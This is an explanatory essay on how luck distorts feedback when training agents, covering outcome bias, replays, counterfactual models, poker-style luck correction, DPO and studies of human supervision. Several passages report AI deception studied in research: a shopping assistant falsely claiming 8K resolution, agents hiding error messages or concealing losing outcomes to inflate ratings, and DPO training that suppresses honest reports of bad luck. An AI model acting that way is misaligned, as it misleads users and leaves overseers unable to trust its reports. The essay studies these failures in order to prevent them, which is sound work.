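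As in earlier examples, suppose the learner starts with equal odds that a win is worth 9, 11 or 13, and treats each correction as a near-optimal choice with $\beta$ at 1. Each correction multiplies the odds of 9 against 11 by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. After 50 corrections the odds are about 72 billion to one, so the learner is almost certain that gambling is wrong, and more such reviews would only make it more certain. If the learner counted the 50 winning runs as approved, it would have equal evidence for both options and would estimate that a win is worth 10, which makes the gamble no better than playing safe.

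Reviewing only losses does harm even when the reviewers are good at judging decisions. Suppose they are right 90% of the time, and the agent plays safe in 100 runs and gambles in another 100. Gambling is always the better decision here, but half the gambles lose, while playing safe never does. The reviewers therefore see 50 losing gambles and no safe runs, and they wrongly correct about five of the gambles to "safe". If the learner trains only on corrections, every correction it learns from is wrong. If the same reviewers saw 40 runs picked at random, about 20 of each kind, they would make about 18 corrections to "gamble" and two to "safe".

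### Picking runs at random and hiding the result

Doctors face the same problem when they review their own cases. *Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making* advises surgeons to review good outcomes as well as complications, and to ask whether they succeeded for the right reasons.

Reviewers can still review failures more often than successes, as long as every run has some chance of being reviewed. If they review all 50 losing gambles and a random 10 of the 50 winning ones, the learner can count each reviewed win five times. If they review only losses, no weighting can make up for the missing wins.

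Random selection doesn't help if the reviewers judge by results. They would correct the losing gambles and approve the winning ones, and the learner would again conclude that the two options are equal. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors each reviewed six cases with unclear diagnoses. Each case had two versions, which differed only in a final sentence about whether the patient did well or badly. The supervisors rated the trainees' decisions 6.26 out of 10 on average after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, where a score of 5 or less meant insufficient performance. The outcome affected their scores even though most of their written feedback was about the reasoning process.

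Asking people to judge only the decision may not work, so it is safer to stop the recording when the agent acts. Medical researchers call this outcome blinding. It matters when criteria are vague. An assessor who knows that a patient later had a serious heart problem may be more likely to rate the patient's history as highly suspicious, according to *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events*, a plan for reviewing studies of a test for chest pain.

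Hiding the result from reviewers takes almost no effort, but it removes information. Reviewers who don't know the odds would have to estimate them another way, such as from the win rate over many runs, and the learner would need separate data on how people react to winning and losing.

### Replaying the decision

With a simulator, or a task that we can reset, we can return to the disputed state and repeat the agent's action many times. If the returns have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the action's true advantage over the alternative is $\Delta$, the average difference stands two standard errors above zero after

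$$n=\left(\frac{2\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

replays, assuming that the alternative has a fixed return. For our gamble against the safe option, this is $(2\times 10.5/0.5)^2$, or about 1,760. Even then, the estimate has only about an even chance of passing that threshold, because it is as likely to fall below its true value as above it. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 3,560 replays. A coin toss for +1,000 or −10 needs only about five to reach two standard errors, since its mean of 495 is nearly as large as its standard deviation.

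These calculations use the rewards, which the learner doesn't know yet. But the simulator can count how often each outcome occurs, and a person can then judge the bet knowing its odds, without watching the replays. After 1,760 replays, the win rate is accurate to within about 2.4 percentage points (two standard errors), which is just enough to distinguish a fair coin from the break-even chance of 47.6%.

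In longer tasks, the result also depends on what the agent does after the disputed action. Replays that continue with the agent's own policy $\mu$ estimate $Q^\mu$, so a sound action can look bad because the agent would waste the opportunity it created. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that such replays can still provide a good training signal. If we subtract the average return from the same state when $\mu$ chooses the action too, we get the advantage $A^\mu$. For any new policy $\pi$, the expected returns $J$ of the two policies satisfy

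$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t A^\mu(s_t,a_t)\right]=J(\pi)-J(\mu).$$

Since $J(\mu)$ is fixed, the policy that collects the most advantage also has the highest expected return. Jia and colleagues show that using $Q^\mu$ itself as the reward can lead to worse policies, much as mistaking value for reward can.

### Giving both choices the same luck

When the alternative is also risky, we can save replays by running both choices with the same random numbers. The variance of the difference between two returns $X$ and $Y$ is

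$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

With separate draws, the covariance of the two returns is zero. If the same luck helps or hurts both choices, the covariance is positive and much of the noise cancels in the comparison. Shared luck doesn't help when comparing a choice with the safe option, because the safe option's return never varies.

Suppose instead that the agent bet with the 45% coin and lost, and the person says it should have picked up the fair coin. The fair coin is better by 1.05 on average. A simulator can toss each coin by drawing a number between 0 and 1, with the fair coin winning if the number is below 0.5. We could make the other coin win on numbers below 0.45, or on numbers above 0.55. Both rules give it the right odds, but they have very different effects:

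| How the simulator tosses the coins | Standard deviation of the difference | Pairs needed for two standard errors | Chance that the fair coin would have won, given that the 45% coin lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draws | 14.8 | 796 | 50% |
| Same draw, both win on low numbers | 4.6 | 76 | 9% |
| Same draw, one wins on low numbers and the other on high | 20.4 | 1,516 | 91% |

Sharing draws can therefore cut the work by a factor of ten or nearly double it. In a longer task, the simulator also must use the same draw for the same event in both runs. For example, if one choice leads to an extra random event, every later draw may go to the wrong event unless the programmer prevents it.

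The average difference is 1.05 in all three rows, so the simulator's designer can choose whichever rule needs the fewest replays. But the last column, which shows what would have happened on this occasion, depends entirely on the rule.

### What would have happened this time?

A structural causal model specifies how the same luck would affect different actions. In the model, each next state is a fixed function of the current state, the action and hidden noise, which represents luck. To find out what would have happened under a different action, we infer from the observed next state what the noise could have been, then apply the function again with that noise and the new action.

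Many such models can fit the same data. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four possible outcomes, where two models assign the same probabilities to the outcomes under each action but make different predictions about what would have happened under another action. One model predicts a change to an outcome that the new action makes less likely, even though the new action leaves the probability of the observed outcome unchanged. We couldn't tell which model is right from any amount of data, because we never see both actions taken with the same noise.

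Oberst and Sontag assume counterfactual stability, which means that a different action can change the outcome only if it multiplies the new outcome's probability by a larger factor than the original outcome's. Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. For each possible next state, it adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the state's probability, and the state with the highest total occurs. To work out what would have happened under another action, we use random numbers consistent with what did happen and the new action's probabilities.

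In our example, the model implies that the fair coin would have won whenever the 45% coin did. The fair coin's extra five percentage points must then come from the 55% of cases in which the 45% coin lost, so it would have won $5/55$, or 9%, of those cases. This is plausible, but we can't check it.

We also can't tell from such an answer whether the decision was an error. When our original gamble loses, we know without any model that the safe option would have returned 10 more, yet the gamble was still right. Oberst and Sontag prove that we can recover the expected difference between two policies by subtracting each observed run's return from what the other policy would have returned, then averaging over all the runs. In the example, playing safe would have been 11 worse in the winning runs and 10 better in the losing ones, which averages to 0.5 worse. If we looked only at losing runs, we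 would conclude that playing safe was 10 better, which is the mistake the reviewers made at the start of this section.

Counterfactual runs are more useful for choosing which cases experts should review. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and used the records to learn a treatment policy. They hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes. Standard evaluation methods wrongly rated the learned policy above the simulated physicians' policy, and the average over counterfactual runs was just as optimistic. But the counterfactual model also identified the 10% of patients who had died and whom it expected the new policy to save. One of these patients' records showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. An expert with the full record could have noticed this problem,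 which did not appear in the averages.

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) calculates the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities under any causal model consistent with the known transition probabilities, instead of relying on a single model. For the fair coin, the chance of winning ranges from 9% to 91%. Two assumptions together narrow this to between 9% and 50%. The first is counterfactual stability. The second is that observing an outcome can't make it less likely under a different action, and failing to observe a possible outcome can't make it more likely.

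The ranges are less informative when outcomes depend more on luck. With both assumptions, their average width was 0.08 in a grid world with little randomness and 0.55 in a more random version. Lally and colleagues also used the ranges to find policies that do well even under the least favourable causal model. In the more random grid, these policies had an average worst-case value of −81, compared with −230 for policies based on the Gumbel-max model. This is expected, since only their method optimises for the worst case. Their method also requires the true transition probabilities. If these are estimated, errors could make its policies unreliable.

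### Subtracting the luck

We can estimate how lucky a decision's outcome was and subtract that from the return, without rerunning the decision. Poker researchers have developed this idea furthest, because a poker match against people can take weeks. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) mentions a match in which professionals played 80,000 hands against the program Claudico. The professionals won by what players consider a huge margin, but the result was only borderline statistically significant.

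AIVAT extends the correction by Zinkevich and colleagues, which removes the estimated effect of the cards. If $\hat u$ is a guess at the value of each outcome, the corrected return is

$$G-\left(\hat u(\text{what happened})-\mathbb{E}\left[\hat u(\text{what could have happened})\right]\right).$$

AIVAT applies the same correction to players' randomised choices when their strategy is known. Opponents can't see a player's private cards, so they would have acted the same way whatever those cards were. AIVAT therefore also averages the result over all the hands the player could have held, weighted by how likely each is given how the player acted.

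If we guess that a win in our example is worth 11 and a loss −10, the corrected return is 0.5 whether the gamble wins or loses, so one run is enough. If we guess 8 and −8, the corrected returns are 3 and −2. Their average is still 0.5, but their standard deviation is 2.5 instead of 10.5, so we need 100 runs instead of about 1,760. The correction also depends on having the right odds. If we wrongly think that the coin wins 60% of the time, guessing 11 and −10 makes the corrected return 2.6 after every run, although the true average is 0.5.

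In tests on a million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 68%, from 26.0 to 8.1 chips per hand, so an evaluator would need only about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. Correcting for the cards alone reduced the standard deviation by just 18%, partly because the value estimates came from a simplified game that ignored most differences between cards. In Leduc hold'em, a much smaller game, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation when its value estimates matched how the players behaved, and 48% to 75% when one player behaved very differently from what the estimates assumed. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), the technique was even more effective with the poker program DeepStack.

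Correcting for luck can change the conclusion drawn from a match. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) discusses 10,000 hands that the program Pluribus played against professionals. Pluribus lost 70 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of poker's two compulsory bets) per hand, with a standard error of 88. After correction with AIVAT, the estimate was a gain of 48, with a standard error of 25.

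Kim and Sandholm warn that evaluators must choose the value estimates before they see the results. Suppose our gamble is played ten times and wins three, for an average return of −3.7. If $d$ is the guessed gap between the value of a win and a loss, the corrected average is $-3.7+0.2d$. The true gap of 21 gives 0.5, but someone who wanted the gamble to look excellent could choose 50 and report 6.3. With the Pluribus data, Kim and Sandholm chose value estimates that made all 14 players appear to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. By changing the estimates, they could also make any given player appear to have either won or lost.

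Poor value estimates can also add noise. When Kim and Sandholm learned their own estimates from a small sample of hands, the standard error rose from 88 to 99. Giving less weight to hands whose values were more uncertain lowered it to 75, although such weights can bias the result if they are related to how well the player did.

A reward learner could take its value estimates from its current reward model, as long as it freezes them before collecting the next batch of feedback. But it would need accurate odds, which are easier to get for a pack of cards than for most real tasks. The correction also needs a number to subtract from, such as a rating that tracks the return. A comparison only shows which trajectory was preferred, so the learner would have to include luck in its preference model instead.

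### Learning from totals alone

With enough runs, a learner doesn't have to decide which were unlucky. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) study an agent that receives one score per run, the sum of that run's rewards. They argue that people can score a whole car journey more easily than every action in it.

The agent estimates the reward of each state and action by least squares, choosing rewards whose sums over each run best match that run's score. For example, if a run that visits A twice and B once scores 5, and a run that visits each once scores 3, A must be worth 2 and B 1. If luck takes the agent to a good state, the method credits the state rather than the action that led there. The agent can then use the transition probabilities to work out how good the action is on average.

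The agent needs more data than it would with a reward after every step. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per run and $K$ runs, Efroni and colleagues guarantee that the agent's total shortfall from the best policy grows no faster than about $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{K}$ when it must also learn the transitions. With a reward after every step, the best possible guarantee is about $H\sqrt{SAK}$, which is smaller by a factor of $S^{3/2}A\sqrt{H}$. They don't know how much of this gap is unavoidable, but part of it comes from making the algorithm fast enough to run.

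For a fixed dataset that covers the relevant states and actions well, Jia and colleagues prove that learning from totals increases the data needed by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps, $H$. Ren and Xie (2026) find the exact rate in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and the score is right on average for each trajectory, a learner needs about $H^4/\epsilon^2$ trajectories to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy. With a reward after every step, it needs about $H^3/\epsilon^2$, so learning a 100-step task from totals takes roughly 100 times as many trajectories.

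A rough calculation gives the fourth power. To be within $\epsilon$ overall, the learner has to judge each of $H$ choices to within about $\epsilon/H$, using scores that can vary by as much as $H$. The ratio of $H$ to $\epsilon/H$ is $H^2/\epsilon$, and the number of runs needed grows with its square, $H^4/\epsilon^2$.

Noisy scores can make this much data necessary even when transitions are deterministic. Ren and Xie prove this using a task in which the agent passes through a fixed sequence of states and picks one of two actions in each. If the scores were also exact, the learner could solve for the rewards as in the example with A and B, using about as many suitably varied runs as there are unknown rewards.

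Deterministic transitions make the algorithm simpler. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that collect their own data. Without random transitions, the reward at each step is exactly $Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_{t+1})$, so the agent can fit a value function directly to the total scores without a separate reward model. This version requires weaker assumptions, but its guarantee does not need fewer runs than the general one. In the general case, learning from total scores takes at most about $H$ times as many runs as the guarantee requires for a comparable algorithm that receives the reward at every step, provided that some fixed mix of states and actions covers everything the agent's possible policies might do.

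Without such coverage, totals can be far less informative than per-step rewards. Chen and colleagues construct two-step tasks with known transitions and a reward that depends on $d$ unknown numbers. An agent that sees the reward after each step needs about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ runs, but the number of runs grows exponentially with $d$ if the agent sees only totals.

The number of attempts a learner needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps if the score records only whether every step succeeded. Ren and Xie describe a deterministic task with two actions per step, one of them right, and a dataset of random attempts. With 20 steps, only about one attempt in a million succeeds, and all the failures get the same score. They prove that a learner may need more than 260,000 attempts to find a policy whose chance of success is within one eighth of the best. A score that counted the successful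 steps would avoid this problem.

Both papers extend their main results to comparisons, and the amount of data needed grows similarly. But the extensions require people to compare trajectories using the average reward for each state and action, so they don't apply if the judge sees how a coin landed and the recorded states don't include the outcome. In that case, a numerical score would still be right on average.

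## How does chance enter feedback on language-model agents?

When people compare two replies to the same prompt, chance can have little effect on the result. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats writing a reply as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the next state is that text plus the token. The model draws its tokens partly at random, but this randomness is part of its decisions, as when an agent tosses a coin to choose between safe and gamble. Nothing else is random, and the run ends with the reply. If the reward depends only on the text, every luck term is zero.

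A language-model agent searches the web, runs programs and writes to people, and it doesn't control what comes back. A server may time out, or a shop may sell its last item a minute before the agent orders it. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), an agent's run lasts 10 to more than 100 turns. If each of 50 tool calls has a 1% chance of failing for reasons outside the agent's control, about 40% of runs contain at least one such failure. Other consequences, such as whether a recommended product is any good, become known only after the person has rated the run.

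### What direct preference optimization does with luck

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and co-authors introduced in 2023, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It assumes that the ideal policy maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this training. A coefficient $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty. The soft value functions then become

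$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a,s')+V(s')\right],\qquad V(s)=\eta\ln\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\eta},$$

and the ideal policy satisfies

$$\eta\ln\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

The right-hand side is an advantage. To connect it with the return, we write $Q(s_t,a_t)$ as $r_t+V(s_{t+1})-L_t$, where the luck term $L_t$ now uses these values. When we add up a whole run, the values in between cancel, as they did in the decomposition of the return:

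$$\eta\sum_t\ln\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=G-V(s_0)-\sum_t L_t.$$

Two runs from one prompt share $V(s_0)$, so it drops out when we subtract one run from the other. The luck doesn't:

$$\eta\sum_t\ln\frac{\pi^*(a^1_t\mid s^1_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^1_t\mid s^1_t)}-\eta\sum_t\ln\frac{\pi^*(a^2_t\mid s^2_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^2_t\mid s^2_t)}=\left(G^1-G^2\right)-\left(\sum_t L^1_t-\sum_t L^2_t\right).$$

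DPO uses the left-hand side as the difference between the two runs' scores in the logistic rule. Single replies involve no luck, so this equals the difference in returns, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that in this case DPO can represent any reward function that the comparisons could reflect. For agents, the left-hand side is a difference in advantages, so DPO's model of the labels is still correct if people judge decisions. If people judge outcomes, their labels depend on $G^1-G^2$, and DPO attributes the luck to the agent's choices.

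Suppose the reference policy chooses the safe option and our gamble equally often, and $\eta$ is 1. The ideal policy gambles 62% of the time, and its log-ratio for gambling is 0.22 whether the gamble wins or loses. But a judge who compares outcomes prefers the gamble only half the time, so DPO leaves the policy at 50%. When the gamble is a 40% chance of winning 1,000, DPO, like CPL, trains the policy to take it only 40% of the time. If $\eta$ is 0.1, the policy takes it only 1.7% of the time, because a weaker penalty lets the policy move further in the wrong direction.

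These runs end with the outcome, but an agent usually writes something afterwards, and DPO scores that text too. Suppose the agent always closes by reporting the result, as the reference policy nearly always would. The report earns no reward, so its log-ratio should be about zero. But the report differs between winning and losing runs and the decision to gamble doesn't, so DPO can fit the labels better by changing the report's log-ratio. With $\eta$ and the judge's $\beta$ both at 1, it fits them exactly if the log-ratio of gambling is 11 above that of playing safe and the log-ratio of reporting a loss is −21. The resulting policy gambles more than 99.9% of the time and almost never reports a loss. It would do the same if a win were worth only 9 and the gamble were a bad bet. Real training would produce a much weaker effect, and a dataset with many different reports of losses would weaken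 it further, since they can't all become unlikely. But DPO would still make honest reports of bad luck somewhat less likely.

Chance is a milder problem for methods that train on numerical rewards than for DPO, where more data only brings the policy closer to the wrong answer. GRPO, a common numerical-reward method, runs the agent several times on the same task. In the version that *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, every token the agent wrote in a run gets the same credit, which is the run's reward minus the group's average. A chance failure therefore counts against everything the agent did in that run, but the same actions get more credit in lucky runs, and the errors average out over enough runs.

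### Predictable tools and unpredictable ones

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, derive the same luck term for models that solve maths problems by writing code and reading its output. Their version of DPO leaves the tool's messages out of the loss. This is correct because the tool is equally likely to return a given message whichever policy wrote the code, so that probability cancels from the ratio. But the message still affects the return, so they stress that their loss is valid only if the luck term is zero.

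The output of tools in these tasks is usually deterministic, since the same code gives the same output every time. Training raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH set. The training labels came from checking final answers rather than from people.

For unpredictable tools and conversations, Xiong and colleagues suggest that future work could learn a value function, use it to estimate the luck in each run, and include that estimate in the comparison. If a winning gamble returned 11 more than the safe option, the learner would attribute 10.5 of the difference to luck and 0.5 to the decision. This correction would need good estimates of the odds, as the poker corrections do. It would suit only labels based on outcomes, because labels that judge the decisions themselves include no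 luck to subtract.

Several later papers acknowledge the problem or avoid it by assumption. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) points out that a user's next question can be highly random, so the proof that DPO learns a value function doesn't carry over to conversations. It proposes a different algorithm for them. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) makes the same point about tool outputs and users' replies. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) applies DPO to winning and losing episodes and, like Xiong and colleagues, omits the environment's tokens from the loss. *DRIFT* (2026) assumes that a wrong answer always brings the same short message asking the model to try again, which is reasonable for an automatic checker but not for a person. Rafailov and colleagues suggested that DPO on full runs could teach web-browsing agents to explore well, but their proof doesn't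 cover websites that respond unpredictably.

### Judging each step by what came before it

Since DPO reads judgements of decisions correctly, one remedy is to collect labels of that kind, or to build regret into the training formula. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* does the latter with a method called RePO. It uses Cho and colleagues' definition of regret, which takes account of how the policy $\mu$ that wrote the text would have continued:

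$$\text{regret}(s,a)=-\eta\left[\ln\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}-D(s,a)\right].$$

The log-ratio is the same as in DPO. The new term $D$ measures how far $\mu$ is expected to depart from the ideal policy in the rest of the run.

The researchers trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 16,000 synthetic comparisons of answers. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by GPT-4 Turbo, the larger model's length-adjusted win rate was 55.1% with RePO and 32.9% with DPO. KTO, a method based on prospect theory, reached 52.3% and beat RePO on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, by 63.9% to 60.1%.

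They also trained models on about 69,000 pairs of correct and incorrect maths solutions. On MATH, the larger model scored 65.5% with RePO, 67.4% with KTO and 56.7% with DPO. But a later table gives DPO 63.7%, which would cut RePO's lead from about nine points to two. No people labelled the comparisons or judged the answers, and the tasks involved no chance after the model started writing. The results therefore support RePO as a training method, but they don't show that people judge by regret or that RePO works when outcomes depend partly on luck.

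*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* labels the steps of an argument without using the final answer. It starts with a chain of reasoning that a symbolic prover has verified, changes one step, and recomputes all later steps as if the changed one were true. The prover then confirms that the changed step doesn't follow from what came before. The location of the first error is known, and the later steps show its consequences. Methods that need fewer resources often infer a step's quality by continuing the solution from that step many times and counting the correct answers.

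A model trained on these labels was better at choosing among eight candidate solutions to logic problems, with average accuracy rising from 52.8% to 59.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 56.7% to 61.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The best rivals in those families reached 57.5% and 61.0%, respectively. On 100 synthetic chains, GPT-5 classified 86.6% of steps correctly but found the first error only 57.5% of the time.

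A prover can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether a gamble was worth taking. For agents that use tools, *Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the judge instead. In its example, a user wants item A and insists on paying by gift card. The agent selects item B by mistake, checks B's stock, continues with B after a message reveals the mismatch, switches back to A, and finally pays by credit card. The stock check gets no blame of its own because it was reasonable given what the agent had seen, but continuing with B after the message does get blame.

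The ECHO method separates these cases in two passes. The judge first reads the whole run and proposes steps that may have been errors or repairs. It then rates up to eight steps separately, seeing only what the agent could see when it took each one, which is a form of outcome blinding. If a tool fails through no fault of the agent, the judge rates only how the agent responded. When two steps contribute to the same bad consequence, ECHO splits the penalty between them. It also limits the credit for repairing an error to a fraction of the penalty for making it, so that the agent can't gain reward by creating problems and then solving them.

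ECHO scored highest on five of six tool-use benchmarks with models of both 4 and 8 billion parameters. With the larger model, it led on those five by 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points. These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of hiding the outcome, because the rival models differed in other ways too. Diao and colleagues report that further tests with parts of the method removed support each component.

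### Outcome bias in language models

Language models that replace human judges may also show outcome bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists as a known fault that such models may overlook errors in the reasoning and check only whether the final result is correct. People have a similar weakness. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), they again rated the physician's decision to operate higher when the patient survived (1.66) than when the patient died (0.88).

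Some agents also give themselves feedback, by writing lessons after each run and reading them before the next. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether these lessons pass on the effects of chance. The study used 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices, each with two interchangeable tools. A log showed that one tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its past runs and the other in 50% to 70%. The logs were long enough that no single new result could change which tool had the better record.

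In each task, a scripted agent used one of the tools, and Nakayashiki assigned the run either a success or a random failure. A language model then wrote a lesson from the run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, an existing memory system. A fresh session of the same model received the full log, the result of the previous run and one saved note. It then chose a tool for the next run. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers.

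After the better tool failed by chance, the models chose the worse one 11.6% of the time if they had read the lesson from that failure. The rate was 0.4% if they had instead read an irrelevant note or a lesson written from a success. When the worse tool succeeded by luck, reading the lesson had almost no effect. The models chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time after reading the lesson and 0.3% after reading the irrelevant note.

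Part of this effect may be caution rather than bias. It was about 4 percentage points in the half of the tasks where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. It was about 18 points in the other half, where a failure could reasonably be taken as a sign that the tool had just broken. Even there, the lesson added no new evidence, because every model already had the log and the result.

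The average also hides large differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the conditions used to measure this effect. Six models showed a clear effect. The table gives the share of runs in which each of them chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance, depending on the note it had read:

| Model | Lesson, original instructions | Lesson, with a reminder about luck | Lesson, same instructions after success and failure | Irrelevant note |
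|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The reminder was to consider whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew, which a single outcome doesn't settle. The other revision dropped ReasoningBank's separate instructions for failed runs and let the model say that nothing needed to change. This helped more on average, perhaps because the original instructions for failures ask for recovery procedures, which presupposes that something needs fixing. Three lessons that Nakayashiki prints advised switching tools after an error within a run, but the model reading them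 wrongly applied this advice to the first choice of the next run. So the models may have been misapplying sensible advice rather than judging the original decision to be bad.

Each model read one lesson once, in an artificial task with two options. The experiment doesn't show whether such errors build up as an agent accumulates lessons, or how often they occur in practice.

### Feedback after the consequences

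A person who rates advice straight away has to guess how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping assistants that could see the products' features while the customer could not. When training rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction, ratings went up but customers made worse purchases. For example, an assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer required.

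One remedy is to simulate what happens next and show it to the rater before asking for feedback. A simulated customer buys something, learns whether it meets the requirement, and only then compares the assistants. The simulation may contain errors, but it doesn't depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes. In the experiments, a language model played both the customer and the judge, and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of task.

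The researchers then tested the trained assistants with 200 people. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Utility was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before | Rating after | Utility | Regretted the decision |
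|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After simulated consequences | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

This is good evidence that people were better served by the second assistant, although its training feedback was simulated.

The result is compatible with hiding outcomes from reviewers because the two remedies deal with different kinds of missing information. A television's resolution was already fixed when the assistant recommended it, so revealing it helps the rater judge the advice, whereas the result of a later coin toss is no evidence of whether the advice was good. If an assistant honestly recommends our gamble and the rater sees one simulated toss, luck will raise or lower the rating by 10.5 points. If the rater sees many simulated tosses, they can learn the odds instead. Raters should therefore learn the facts that held when the agent acted and the range of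 what could have followed, but not how one particular toss landed.

### When the agent controls what the rater sees

People often see only part of an agent's run. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that installs software and can redirect error messages so the user never sees them. If the user takes the absence of error messages as a good sign, the agent learns to hide them.

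In Lang and colleagues' model, the person sees observations $\vec o$ instead of the full run $\vec s$ and forms a belief $B(\vec s\mid\vec o)$ about what happened. The person then compares runs by the logistic rule, using the expected return under that belief. A system trained without accounting for this partial view learns to maximise how good its runs look. Lang and colleagues prove that when each run always produces the same observations, a resulting policy that is not truly optimal must show at least one of two faults: deceptive inflation, where it makes its results look better than they are, and overjustification, where it sacrifices real value to make a good impression.

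When returns depend partly on chance, an agent can raise its ratings by hiding bad luck. Suppose our agent can conceal the result of a gamble, and the rater knows the odds but not when the agent conceals results. The rater scores a concealed gamble at its mean of 0.5, so an agent that shows every win and conceals every loss appears to average $(11+0.5)/2=5.75$ per gamble. If a win is worth only 9, the gambles appear to average 4.25 although their true mean is −0.5, so the agent learns to take a gamble that loses on average. A rater who knew that the agent concealed only losses would score concealed gambles at −10, and the agent would gain nothing by concealing them. Outcome blinding avoids this incentive because the designer hides every result.

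A learner that knows the rater's beliefs can correct for them, at least in part. Lang and colleagues prove that the feedback then determines each run's return up to a constant and a remaining ambiguity, which may be zero or large enough to allow very bad policies. In our gamble, if the rater never sees any results, the learner can infer only the average of a win and a loss from the ratings. The correction also requires the designer to know what the rater believes, and their experiments supporting it are only small proofs of concept.

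### How people correct agents that use computers

Recent studies have observed people supervising real agents, but have not tried to separate errors from bad luck. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) examines why users step in. Some did so because the agent clicked the wrong element, repeated itself or ignored a requirement such as a price limit. Users also stepped in when a page failed to load, or to prevent a mistake they feared would be irreversible, so not every takeover followed a bad action.

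Agents also miss corrections. *Are We There Yet?* (2026) recorded blind people using agents to operate desktop software, and found that many failures occurred when the agent kept going instead of pausing, asking or adapting to what the user had said. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark for professional software, includes a mode in which an expert takes over after a critical error, fixes it and hands control back. Success in this mode, as in other rescued runs, is weak evidence about the agent's earlier decisions.

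Other tests replace the human supervisor. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) asks an agent to continue a run that already contains a hidden error. Depending on the condition, the researchers tell the agent nothing about the error, only that one exists, or where it is and what kind it is. This lets them separate noticing an error from repairing it. In the two conditions with a notice, they also tell the agent that the error caused the failure, so it doesn't have to consider bad luck as the cause.

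Correcting an agent for a chance failure matters more when the correction has lasting effects. *TellOnce* (2026) turns users' corrections of coding agents into rules that apply to later tasks. This is better than having to repeat the same correction, but if a user reacts to a chance failure by telling the agent never to use a tool again, one unlucky run could affect many later ones. The researchers simulated the users' feedback and checked the simulation against real correction histories. They warn that ambiguous or context-specific corrections may be hard to interpret reliably.
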